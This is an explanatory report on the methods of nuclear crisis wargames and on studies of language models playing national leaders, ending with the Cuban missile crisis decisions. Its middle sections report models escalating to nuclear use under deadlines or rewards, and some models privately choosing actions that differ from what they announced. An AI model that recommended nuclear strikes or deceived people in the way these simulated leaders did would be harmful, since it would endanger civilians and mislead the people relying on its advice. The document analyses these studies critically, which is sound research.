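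SIGNAL's scoring also gives players different incentives from leaders in a real crisis. Players win by finishing ahead of two others, so one player's gain in the final score is always another's loss, whereas leaders in a nuclear crisis can all lose. Some players ignored the score and provoked others for fun or fired nuclear weapons at random. Others tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the rules made impossible. Even a few such players can distort the count of a rare event. Two of the three players in each game have nuclear weapons, so if one in fifty of these nuclear-armed players fires for amusement, about 4 per cent of games will contain a nuclear strike unrelated to strategy.

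### Reasons that the scenario leaves out

The designers of SIGNAL wanted to know whether low-yield and other specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. To avoid influencing the answer, they gave nuclear strikes roughly the same cost as other military actions and let players work out their own rules for nuclear use. This treats both versions of the game equally, but it removes the political difficulty of crossing the nuclear threshold, which in reality exists before any crisis begins. *Politically unthinkable*, an article on scenarios of nuclear use, argues that strategists tend to leave out this difficulty. It proposes adding political factors that researchers can observe in real crises and wars involving nuclear states.

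If that is right, SIGNAL should produce too much nuclear use in both versions, and the comparison between them may also be distorted. If a smaller weapon weakens a political barrier that real leaders feel and players do not, the game would understate the weapon's effect. If the barrier holds against nuclear weapons of every size, the game would show an effect that does not exist.

In *Wargames Can’t Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, RAND researcher Heath (2023) finds the opposite fault in games about Taiwan. Heath observes that designers usually start with the present world and add an incident that sets off the war. But the present world has many reasons for peace, such as trade and moderate threat perceptions, which partly explain why no war has happened. Players then find the war hard to believe, and designers limit it to a short fight near Taiwan between a few countries.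 But past wars between great powers drew in many states and often lasted for years.

Heath recommends that designers base the political side of a scenario on countries that went to war. This would make the war more believable, but it would introduce a new bias if designers looked only at crises that ended in fighting. Hostile relations and a series of confrontations also preceded crises that ended peacefully, including several between India and Pakistan. Designers would need to study both kinds of crisis to learn which conditions made the difference.

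### Opponents who follow a script

In the International Crisis Wargame, each of 115 teams plays the cabinet of "Our State", with no live opponent. Our State is in a dispute over a border region with an equally strong nuclear power, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising and takes over the region. In the second, it invades and mobilises its nuclear forces. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) varied what the teams knew about cyber attacks on nuclear command systems, the equipment and procedures through which leaders order a launch. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching, some learned that Other State had such a weapon against them, some were in both situations, and some were in neither.

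| What the team had | Nuclear forces on alert, scenario 1 | Nuclear weapons used, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon, and exposed to one | 38% | 11% |
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Exposed only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the second scenario, 9 per cent of teams, at most ten, used nuclear weapons. All of them had the cyber weapon, and the chance of that would be well under 1 in 100 if the weapon had made no difference. The difference in alerts is less certain. If the groups were of equal size, it is about 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9.

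Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon in their game unrealistically powerful, reasoning that if even this weapon had no effect, they could dismiss weaker ones too. It did have an effect, so their result is best read as an upper limit on the effect of real cyber weapons. An ordinary one might silence one of several communication channels, and their result doesn't show whether that would matter at all.

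The 9 per cent is the share of teams that chose nuclear use straight after reading about an invasion. Because the teams had no opponent, it is not the share of such crises that would become nuclear. About four in ten teams with the cyber weapon had put their nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario. A real opponent would have noticed and might have prepared to strike or asked for talks, but neither could happen in this game. Other State also invaded no matter how patient a team had been, because the second scenario did not depend on what players did in the first. The design therefore cannot capture a spiral in which each side frightens the other, or a settlement that both sides reach.

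Lin-Greenberg's games were one-sided too. This matters because a further wargame suggested that leaders are more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect no retaliation. Suppose that a government retaliates half as often when it loses a drone as when it loses a crewed aircraft, but its rival shoots down drones three times as often. There would then be 50 percent more retaliations over drones than over crewed aircraft, even though the one-sided game had correctly predicted the government's restraint after each loss.

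A script also makes drastic choices easy. Several teams in the International Crisis Wargame responded to the threat against their command system by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch. One team told Other State that its commanders would retaliate for a successful cyber attack on the system as well as for a nuclear one. A team only has to write a sentence in its response plan to do this. A real government would need new procedures, new equipment and officers willing to accept the change, so the games probably overstate how readily a cabinet would do it during a crisis. The motive is more believable, because a government with years to prepare could fear the same weakness and choose the same solution.

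### Steering by people and by rules

Researchers who script the opponent do so partly to avoid the bias of a control team. SIGNAL goes further by using fixed rules to decide the result of every move. This makes the games comparable, but the rules still reflect the designers' judgement. The designers put valuable resources in small neutral countries between the players' territories to create possible causes of conflict. Those countries made up about 17 per cent of the map and received 39 per cent of the tokens players used to signal where they might act. Anyone can read a rulebook and change one rule to see what happens, which isn't possible with an umpire's intuition. Researchers writing in War on the Rocks found that language models playing a crisis game took ways out of the crisis until the researchers changed the game itself.

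Experienced people do not always act as a game's organisers intend. In the Berlin games of 1961, the scenarios pushed officials towards war, but the officials kept avoiding it. The organisers of DETEX, another Cold War game, tried to make small nuclear weapons look as attractive and safe to use as possible. The players still could not see how using them would stop further attacks, according to a passage from the records in Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*.

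### Does it matter who plays?

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines the declassified records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, including DETEX, for the reasons players gave for not using nuclear weapons. Some of the players were senior officials. In twelve games, players cited fear of retaliation. In nine, they said nuclear weapons were unnecessary or would not work, and in eight they cited concern for reputation. They gave ethical reasons in only three games and worried about setting a precedent in one.

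Ludvik, who reviewed the article, accepted its main findings but thought about a quarter of the coding decisions were debatable. In one game, for instance, the players said both that nuclear weapons had no real role in a limited action and that using them might lead to escalation, but Pauly recorded only the second reason. Ludvik also asked whether restraint was surprising in every game. The available summary of one scenario is only "Poland crisis". If Soviet troops were putting down unrest in an allied country, as they did in Hungary in 1956, Americans would have had little reason to use nuclear weapons. People who regard nuclear use as out of the question may also never bring it up, so the small number of ethical reasons is weak evidence against a moral taboo.

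The senior players were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. If presidents behave more like senior officials than like undergraduates, games with students will overstate how willing presidents are to use nuclear weapons.

Researchers debated this question, among others, in the journal *Science*. In 2018 Andrew Reddie, Bethany Goldblum and colleagues, who were developing SIGNAL, proposed running wargames as experiments, with enough players and repetitions to analyze the results statistically. The following year Jenny Oberholtzer and four co-authors replied that data from players unlike real decision-makers don't show how those decision-makers would behave. Lin-Greenberg cites them in support of using military players, who understand weapons and operational risk in ways that students generally don't.

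A researcher who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new weapon doubles nuclear use from 10 to 20 per cent of games needs about 200 teams for each version. With teams of five, that is 2,000 people, and no government could spare that many senior officials. A study of this size therefore has to use other players, but a large sample does not remove the bias they may introduce. Suppose that leaders would use nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of crises of some kind and that online players do so in 10 per cent of games. With 20 games, the estimate would be so rough that its range could still include the true figure. Running 500 games would narrow the range to about 7 to 13 per cent, which excludes the true figure, so the researcher would be more confident in a wrong estimate.

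Research comparing elites with the general public helps settle part of the dispute. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, pooled 162 experimental treatments tested on both groups and concluded in 2020 that scholars overstate the difference between them. Information that makes ordinary people more willing to use force usually has a similar effect on officials. This supports Reddie and Goldblum, because SIGNAL measures how a change in the game affects players' choices. The critics have a stronger case about how often players make a given choice, since Pauly's officials and the Stanford students differed on that.

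However, Kertzer's elites and ordinary citizens were both answering hypothetical questions. Their agreement shows that members of the public can sometimes replace officials in experiments, but not that officials would act in a real crisis as they do in an experiment. Recruiting more senior participants would not resolve that question.

The International Crisis Wargame falls between the two positions. Of its 580 players, 56 per cent described themselves as senior professionals with at least fifteen years' experience, but only about 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise. The Hoover Institution's Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative publishes the game's materials, so other researchers can run it with different players and test whether the cyber weapon has the same effect.

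WESUE, a European Union project based at the University of Southern Denmark, follows Reddie and Goldblum's approach. According to *A closer look at nuclear restraint and escalation*, a project description from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, WESUE planned simplified games in geopolitical software that people could play repeatedly, with randomly assigned differences between versions. Its coordinator, Jean-François Bélanger, turned to games because governments make decisions about escalation largely in private. He began with paper games about escalation in Europe and then developed digital ones, according to CORDIS's *Could war-gaming help turn back the hands of the doomsday clock?* (2026).

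### The wargamer's trilemma

Each of these researchers had to give something up, a choice that *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes as a trilemma. A research game should have analytical utility, meaning that it isolates causes and yields data that answer a question. It should also be realistic, and it should engage the players, so that they care what happens and don't choose at random. Designers can improve a game in one of these respects only by losing something in another.

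Realism makes a game harder to analyse because players bring their own ideas about the real world. In SIGNAL, players treated a large country at the top of an early map as Russia and its western neighbour as Europe. Removing such details helps researchers see which change caused which effect, but may also remove whatever would have influenced a real leader. Realism can also make players lose interest, as it would if they had to choose rations, uniforms and camp layouts for thousands of soldiers. A wide choice of moves keeps players interested but spreads their decisions over more options, so researchers need many more games to find a pattern.

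Island Intercept, a game about Taiwan, makes a different compromise from the International Crisis Wargame. Players represent the United States and China, choose cyber operations from cards, and face a live opponent while an umpire rolls dice. Reddie and colleagues judge that it favours engagement. But players may act out a caricature of Washington or Beijing instead of thinking about the problem.

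| Game | What it does well | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| American games of 1958–72, studied by Pauly | Senior players and long discussions | Repetition of the same scenario, so no measured effects |
| Lin-Greenberg's drone games | Military players, random assignment, a record of the arguments | A live opponent and large numbers |
| International Crisis Wargame | 115 teams in four comparable versions | A live opponent, and any consequences of players' moves |
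| SIGNAL | 479 analysed games with live opponents and fixed rules | Realistic countries and timescales, and mostly expert players |
| Island Intercept | Real countries and live opponents | Control over what players assume about those countries |
| WESUE | Repeated games with random assignment | Much of the detail of a real crisis |

The trilemma is a useful guide to design, but it overstates how much engagement adds to realism. Reddie and colleagues think that competition gives players a stake in the outcome and so makes them behave more as people do in reality. This holds only if players want roughly what leaders want. A SIGNAL player who cares about winning has good reason to attack in round five, while a bored one might not bother. More engagement would therefore make the player behave less like a president, who has to govern the country the next day.

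Reddie and colleagues also recommend combining methods so that one makes up for another's weaknesses. Lin-Greenberg did this by adding the survey of officers to the games, and their similar results make it less likely that a few unusual teams produced the finding. But the officers and the players were both responding to an invented loss, so the survey could not reveal an error that they shared. Comparison with real shootdowns can reveal such an error, and the record suggests that the players were too ready to strike. No comparable record exists for the nuclear choices in SIGNAL or the International Crisis Wargame.

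## Do language models in the role of leaders escalate as people do?

Researchers can have a language model play a president as many times as they like. If models decided as people do, this would end the shortage of games, and since 2024 several groups have tried to find out whether they do.

### The first experiments

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play eight invented nations over fourteen simulated days. Each day every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model then described the consequences. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, all long out of date. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that all five escalated early, even from a neutral opening, and were prone to sudden jumps in escalation. GPT-4-Base escalated most.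 It was the only one whose developers had not trained it on human feedback, a stage in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust it towards those people prefer.

In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and models of that generation a simulated confrontation between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options. Newer models at first gave results similar to Rivera's. Xu and colleagues found this with 12 later models in 2025, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

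Elbaum and Panter then reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they lowered its temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01, the average escalation score fell by 48 per cent. In a separate test at the original temperature, they added fewer than fifty words telling the model to think about de-escalation. The score fell by 57 per cent, and the few nuclear attacks disappeared. They find it reassuring that users can control the tendency to escalate. But if a short instruction can halve the escalation, a researcher who wants a forecast has no way of knowing which instruction best represents a real cabinet.

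### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports 21 games in which language models led two invented nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Payne loosely modelled the states on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962. Alpha has more warheads and a young president who worries about looking weak. Beta has far more troops and a premier whom Payne describes as unpredictable and dramatic.

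Each turn, a model first writes an assessment of the crisis, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement. It then forecasts the opponent's next move. Finally, it publicly signals what it will do and privately chooses an action, which need not match the signal. Both sides act at the same time and see each other's choices only afterwards. The 30 available actions are adapted from Kahn's ladder and range from complete surrender through diplomatic pressure, conventional war and limited nuclear use to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models see a description of each action but not its position on the scale.

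Fixed rules decide the result. The side that chose the higher rung gains territory, and gains more if the gap between the two actions is wider. The game ends at once if one side's lead is large enough; otherwise, the side with more territory when time runs out wins. Any action on the nuclear rungs, even a signal, has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moves it up by one to three rungs. Only the side that took the action knows that this was an accident.

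In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side escalated to limited nuclear use or beyond. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which never rose above nuclear signalling in forty turns. In 16 games, at least one side threatened the other's cities or went further. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, not even the symbolic one. The mildest move any model made was a return to pre-crisis positions, in about 7 per cent of decisions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

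The models signalled their intentions publicly and separately from their actions, so the two could be compared. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but usually went further than it had announced once it reached the nuclear rungs. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. It often wrote that a reputation for unpredictability was useful, which Payne connects with Schelling's idea that a leader can gain by seeming irrational. But the premier's profile already included the word "unpredictable", so Gemini may have been playing the part. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. This shows that the profiles did not dictate behaviour, but they could still have made all three models more aggressive.

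Full strategic war occurred three times, twice by accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 was losing a struggle for its regime's survival with one turn left. It chose several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", but the accident rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. In the other accident, the rule turned GPT-5.2's final warning into full war. Only Gemini chose full war, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which Payne had told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive.

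These two accidents resemble the stray shell in the islands game, because their frequency depends on a number the designer chose. If two sides each spend ten turns on the nuclear rungs with a 10 per cent risk per turn, 88 per cent of games will contain an accident. Payne found at least one accident in 86 per cent of the games. Nobody knows the real rate, so we can't use the accidental wars in these games to estimate how often a real crisis would end that way.

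### What the deadlines did

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of forty turns. In the other twelve, play stopped after 12 to 20 turns and the side with more territory won. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were these:

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, with deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
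| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 escalated to nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate also differed between the two kinds of game, and a difference that large would happen by chance only about three times in a hundred. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover", then used a nuclear weapon and won. The designers of SIGNAL expected this last-round effect from human players, and it may explain much of what looks like a change in the model's character.

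The scenarios with and without deadlines also differed in their stakes. Two of the four with deadlines threatened the state or its government with destruction. In one of them Payne told the player that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in the other that "all options must be considered". The scenarios without deadlines contained nothing like this. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadlines and the stakes cannot be fully separated. Some of the evidence points to the deadline itself. The contest over minerals had a deadline but threatened nobody's survival, and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in it. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, before the program enforced the time limit. Playing every scenario both with and without a deadline would show how much the deadline mattered.

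### How to read the 95 per cent

The 95 per cent is a share of games, and each of the 21 games contained about thirty decisions, or roughly 650 in all. Payne counts 28 moves at or above the rung for limited nuclear use that were followed by another turn. The games' final turns, which this count leaves out, could add at most 42 more, so such moves made up between 4 and 11 per cent of decisions. Even a 5 per cent chance per decision gives a 79 per cent chance of at least one such move over thirty decisions, so a choice that is rare per decision can still appear in most long games.

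The threshold also covers threats, since two of the rungs above limited use are threats against cities. Payne notes three occasions when a side could make such a threat even though nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. An accident could also turn a threat into a strike. The share of games in which a model deliberately fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be lower than 95 per cent.

It would still be high beside the 9 per cent of teams in the International Crisis Wargame, though those teams answered one invasion once.

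### Does the game reward escalation?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to see the same behaviour but at first did not. In their game Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, enter a military crisis. The players initially set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. Over several turns both sides avoided war, although they staged some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

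League and Dawson propose that escalation comes from the objectives of a game rather than the disposition of the model, but add that they have too few runs to distinguish the two. With three runs of each version, even a perfect split, with nuclear use in every run that had the objective and in none that lacked it, would occur by chance one time in twenty. If Red kept its tactical weapons in the last version, the objective may have mattered only in combination with them. The comparison with Payne is even less controlled, because Payne's models had both a defined way to win and a fixed menu of moves, a third of them nuclear. Separating the effects of the objective and the menu would take four versions of one scenario, with and without each. Twenty runs of each version would take 80 games per model.

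Payne's rules resemble the objective that League and Dawson added. Territory decides the winner, the side on the higher rung of the escalation ladder gains it, and every scenario presents defeat as a disaster. A threat against cities wins much less territory until one side has used a smaller nuclear weapon, so a side that wants its threats to work has a reason to use one first. Mutual destruction ends the game only if both sides choose strategic war in the same turn. Fear of retaliation was the most common reason for restraint in Pauly's Cold War games, but in Payne's, a side that chooses strategic war alone can lose much of its army and still win.

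The rules also offer a simple explanation for the lack of concessions. A player who concedes in this game loses territory and gets nothing in return, and the players cannot negotiate a settlement in which each side gives something up. Payne instead suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Still, the rules did not force anyone to escalate, since GPT-5.2 played forty turns against itself under the same scoring without using a nuclear weapon.

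In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models a clear reward for escalation. The test is set in the last round of a board game in which only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and a launch wins with no possible retaliation. The instructions tell the model that its leadership expects it to win, and they never mention civilians. Touchent ran each condition thirty times on nine models. In English, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max always launched, even when Alpha was certain to win anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when Alpha would otherwise lose, but never when the sides were level or Alpha was ahead.

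A person who treated this as a board game might launch too, as some bored SIGNAL players did, so the high launch rates are weak evidence of how a leader would behave. The differences between models are more informative. All the models had the same goal and the same winning move, so the goal cannot fully explain their behavior.

### Does the training text teach it?

Another explanation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats, resolve and credibility. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use or how to accept defeat. Governments' public statements add to the imbalance, because deterrence requires governments to sound willing to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so a model trained on this material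 would have seen the threats but not the doubts.

Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible but untested account, and some evidence fits it. GPT-4-Base, the model closest to raw text, escalated most in Rivera's games. In Touchent's, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones when the sides were level. To find out whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning mattered, Touchent ran a version in which Alpha was already winning and told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral cost and millions of lives, neither of which was in the instructions. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, with its many words for the survivors and relics of the atomic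 bombings, draws attention to the victims. But five of the nine models showed no such effect and launched in most runs in every language.

Later training can instead make models more restrained. Payne suspects that human feedback gave GPT-5.2 its restraint, and that a deadline can override it. Panda and Reddie reverse Payne's hypothesis, describing it as a claim that feedback made models escalate. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the hypothesis, because the company does not publish the details of its training.

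The training-text and game-goal explanations can both be true. Touchent kept the goal fixed and changed the language of the reasoning, League and Dawson changed the goal within one game, and behaviour shifted in both cases. A model may readily produce certain moves because of the text it was trained on, while the rules of the game determine which of those moves are rewarded.

### Models beside students

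Payne's tournament had no human players, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with graduate students at American universities who had played four simulations. Three were about the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented one government or organisation, and in each round it chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options. The wildfire simulation lasted one round and the others lasted two. The models received the same briefings and lists, and the researchers counted how often the models' choices matched the students'.

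| Model | Agreement, round one | Agreement, round two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Random picks from such lists would agree with the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Four of the models clearly did better than that in round one, but none did in round two.

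Solopova and colleagues conclude that models start out close to people and diverge as a crisis grows more complicated. But the models may have diverged from the students in round two because they had not seen what the students were reacting to. The students announced and discussed the results of round one before they chose again, while the printed prompt asked the models to choose for every government in both rounds in a single answer.

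Even the round-one scores are hard to judge, because the data don't show how often two groups of students would have made the same decision. The 63 decisions in that round amount to about one for each role and type of action, so there was hardly ever a second group to compare with the first. A score of 0.54 is poor if groups would nearly always have agreed, but if they would have agreed only half the time, Gemini and Claude matched the students as well as another group would have. In Green's role-plays, groups often reached different decisions in the same conflict, which suggests that even another group of students would score well below 1.

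The models resembled the students more closely on severity. Both chose harsher actions in round two than in round one, and the students' increase was moderate. The same increase would appear if the instructors had written harsher options for the second round. The models' explanations were conciliatory, and about a third were based mainly on stability and de-escalation. This is some evidence against the idea that strategic literature makes models belligerent in general. Agreement was highest in the wildfire scenario and lowest in the Arctic scenario, where the United States was pressing its allies over Greenland.

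Adl and Williams (2026) chose Greenland for *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* partly because of that poor match. Their eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games of five rounds. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future returned escalation almost to its original level. As in Elbaum and Panter's experiment, much of the escalation depended on the wording.

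Adl and Williams also compare the models' actions with the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project's coded record of crises since 1918. Unlike the comparison with students, this checks the models against what governments did, but only loosely. If a third of past crises turned violent and a model chose violence in a third of its games, the frequencies would match even if the model was violent in exactly the crises that governments settled. Greenland is also an awkward case for this comparison because it concerns pressure inside an alliance, while most crises in the record are between rivals.

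### The same question, five times

A model can also give different answers to the same question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and tested eight models on them. In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a real nuclear-armed state and can recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the options each time.

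A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. The figure was 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model chooses a nuclear option in one run out of five on average, three runs will include no nuclear choice about half the time. Small samples are therefore unreliable, including League and Dawson's quiet early games and Payne's single game per pairing and scenario.

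Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often. Even so, it did so in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. All eight models threatened nuclear force far more readily than they used it.

Some inconsistency might be welcome in a crisis simulation, because people disagree too. In 2016, two groups of American officials responded differently to the same imagined Russian strike. A model whose answers varied as much as officials' answers do would be a better stand-in for them than one that always gave the same answer. Nobody can yet tell whether the models' answers vary by the right amount, because Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. They recommend that later researchers collect some.

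They also tested whether a fixed menu distorts the results, which is one possible reason for the difference between Payne's games and League and Dawson's. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers. Across all types of question, most of the models' alternatives combined listed options or attached conditions to them, and only one contained a nuclear element. A fixed menu therefore leaves out some diplomatic responses, but in single questions it does not seem to cause much of the escalation.

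GPT-5.2 took part in four of these studies, so its record shows how much depends on the design:

| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear power | Reached the rung for nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | At most 12 to 20 turns, with territory deciding the winner | Reached that rung in every game |
| Touchent | Last round of a board game, no retaliation possible | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
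| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real state | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Solopova and colleagues | Two rounds of economic, security and political moves | Became harsher gradually, much as students did |

Someone who saw only one of these rows could call the same model a pacifist or a menace.

Models' recommendations also depend on which country they represent. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) found a larger difference in an informal test of newer models that November. In the test, the model leads a country at war and can save 1,000 of its civilians only by a strike that kills 1,000 enemy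 civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 21 when they came from a fictional country and in 27 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer, did not show this pattern. The test used a single dilemma, not a crisis that unfolds over time, but it suggests that testing a model with invented countries may not show how it will behave when it simulates real ones.

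### Evidence about models or about people?

Panda and Reddie argue more generally that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between models yields data about models and very little about how people would fight a nuclear crisis. Payne partly concedes this by calling the subject "machine psychology". Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that human players bring grudges, forget things and care about survival, and doubts that models will ever replace them in games where players argue over what each move achieves.

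The objection is right about the evidence so far but too strong as a principle. Students are not heads of government either, but groups of them in Green's role-plays forecast real decisions better than experts did. Whether a stand-in is good enough depends on how often it matches the people it represents, which researchers can measure. Payne likewise argues that simulation with models is useful only if researchers calibrate it against human reasoning. A model that matched what governments did in a long series of crises absent from its training data would be a useful forecaster, regardless of how it worked internally. No model has been shown to do this, and re-enacting famous crises is a poor test because the models' training data includes how those crises ended.

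League and Dawson reply instead that governments are likely to use AI systems to inform security decisions, so games about those governments ought to include them, and organisers need evidence about the models. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, accepts this use as a stress test of systems that might influence decisions, but argues that no game run with language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. One danger Matlin names is escalation through adjudication, in which a language model both proposes an attack and decides its effects, so that an error in the model can compound. Rivera's games had this weakness, which Payne avoids by using fixed rules. The warning also applies to Panda and Reddie's more modest proposal that models help the control team judge unusual moves while people still play the leaders.

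The most direct test would be to have people play Payne's game with the same profiles, scoring and deadlines. If experienced players also turned to nuclear weapons in most games and never conceded anything, the rules would be the likely cause. If they looked for a bargain that the rules do not allow, the cause would be a difference between people and the models.

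## What happened in the Cuban missile crisis, and how firm is the record?

In October 1962 the United States found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, 90 miles from Florida. The two governments came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. Researchers who want to compare simulated leaders with real ones often start with this crisis. To score a simulation against it, they need to know what each leader chose, what else he could have done and what he knew at the time. Historians have revised their answers to these questions several times since 1962, and have reversed some of them.

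### Seven decisions

On 14 October an American U-2 reconnaissance plane photographed missile sites in western Cuba. Washington had stopped direct flights over the centre of the island five weeks earlier, for fear of losing a plane, and the missiles arrived during the pause. Morgan (2023) argues in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that an earlier discovery would have left more time for diplomacy. President Kennedy heard the news on 16 October. He could have confronted Moscow or warned it privately, but he kept the discovery secret for six days while he planned a response. He did not reveal it even when the Soviet foreign minister visited the White House on 18 October and defended the arms shipments without mentioning missiles.

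Kennedy and a group of advisers, later known as ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council), spent two days discussing mainly military action, from a strike on the missile sites alone to a full invasion. Opinion then moved towards a naval blockade, which won a straw vote by 11 to 6 on 20 October, according to *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023). Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued for the blockade but said that the United States would have to accept the withdrawal of its own missiles from Turkey and Italy, according to the minutes reproduced in JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026). On 21 October the head of Tactical Air Command told Kennedy that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of the Soviet missiles. If all 36 medium-range missiles were on the island, two to four would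 have survived. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October and kept the air strike in reserve.

**Moscow's first response.** The Presidium, the Soviet Union's top leadership committee, met that night knowing only that Kennedy was about to speak. The notes, published as Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), show Khrushchev considering a defence treaty with Cuba, a declaration that the weapons belonged to the Cubans, and the use of tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons against an American landing. His defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, advised waiting for the speech. The next morning the Presidium recalled the ships that were still far from Cuba, including those with the longer-range missiles. It told the *Aleksandrovsk*, which was carrying nuclear warheads and had almost reached Cuba, to head for the closest port.

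**Khrushchev's two letters.** In a long private letter of 26 October, Khrushchev hinted at a settlement if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. ExComm took it as an offer to withdraw the missiles, though McNamara called it "full of holes". In a second, public letter on 27 October, Khrushchev also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed trading the Jupiters, but he kept returning to the idea. In his formal reply, he answered the first letter and ignored the second.

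On the same day, a Soviet battery in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy had said earlier that he would respond to such an attack by striking the battery. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) records General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, urging him to strike it the next day. The Chiefs also wanted a major air strike on Monday 29 October and an invasion a week later. Kennedy put off the decision. That evening, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he called up 24 air reserve squadrons and said that the United States should destroy the batteries if they fired again. The committee did not know that Moscow had forbidden the shot.

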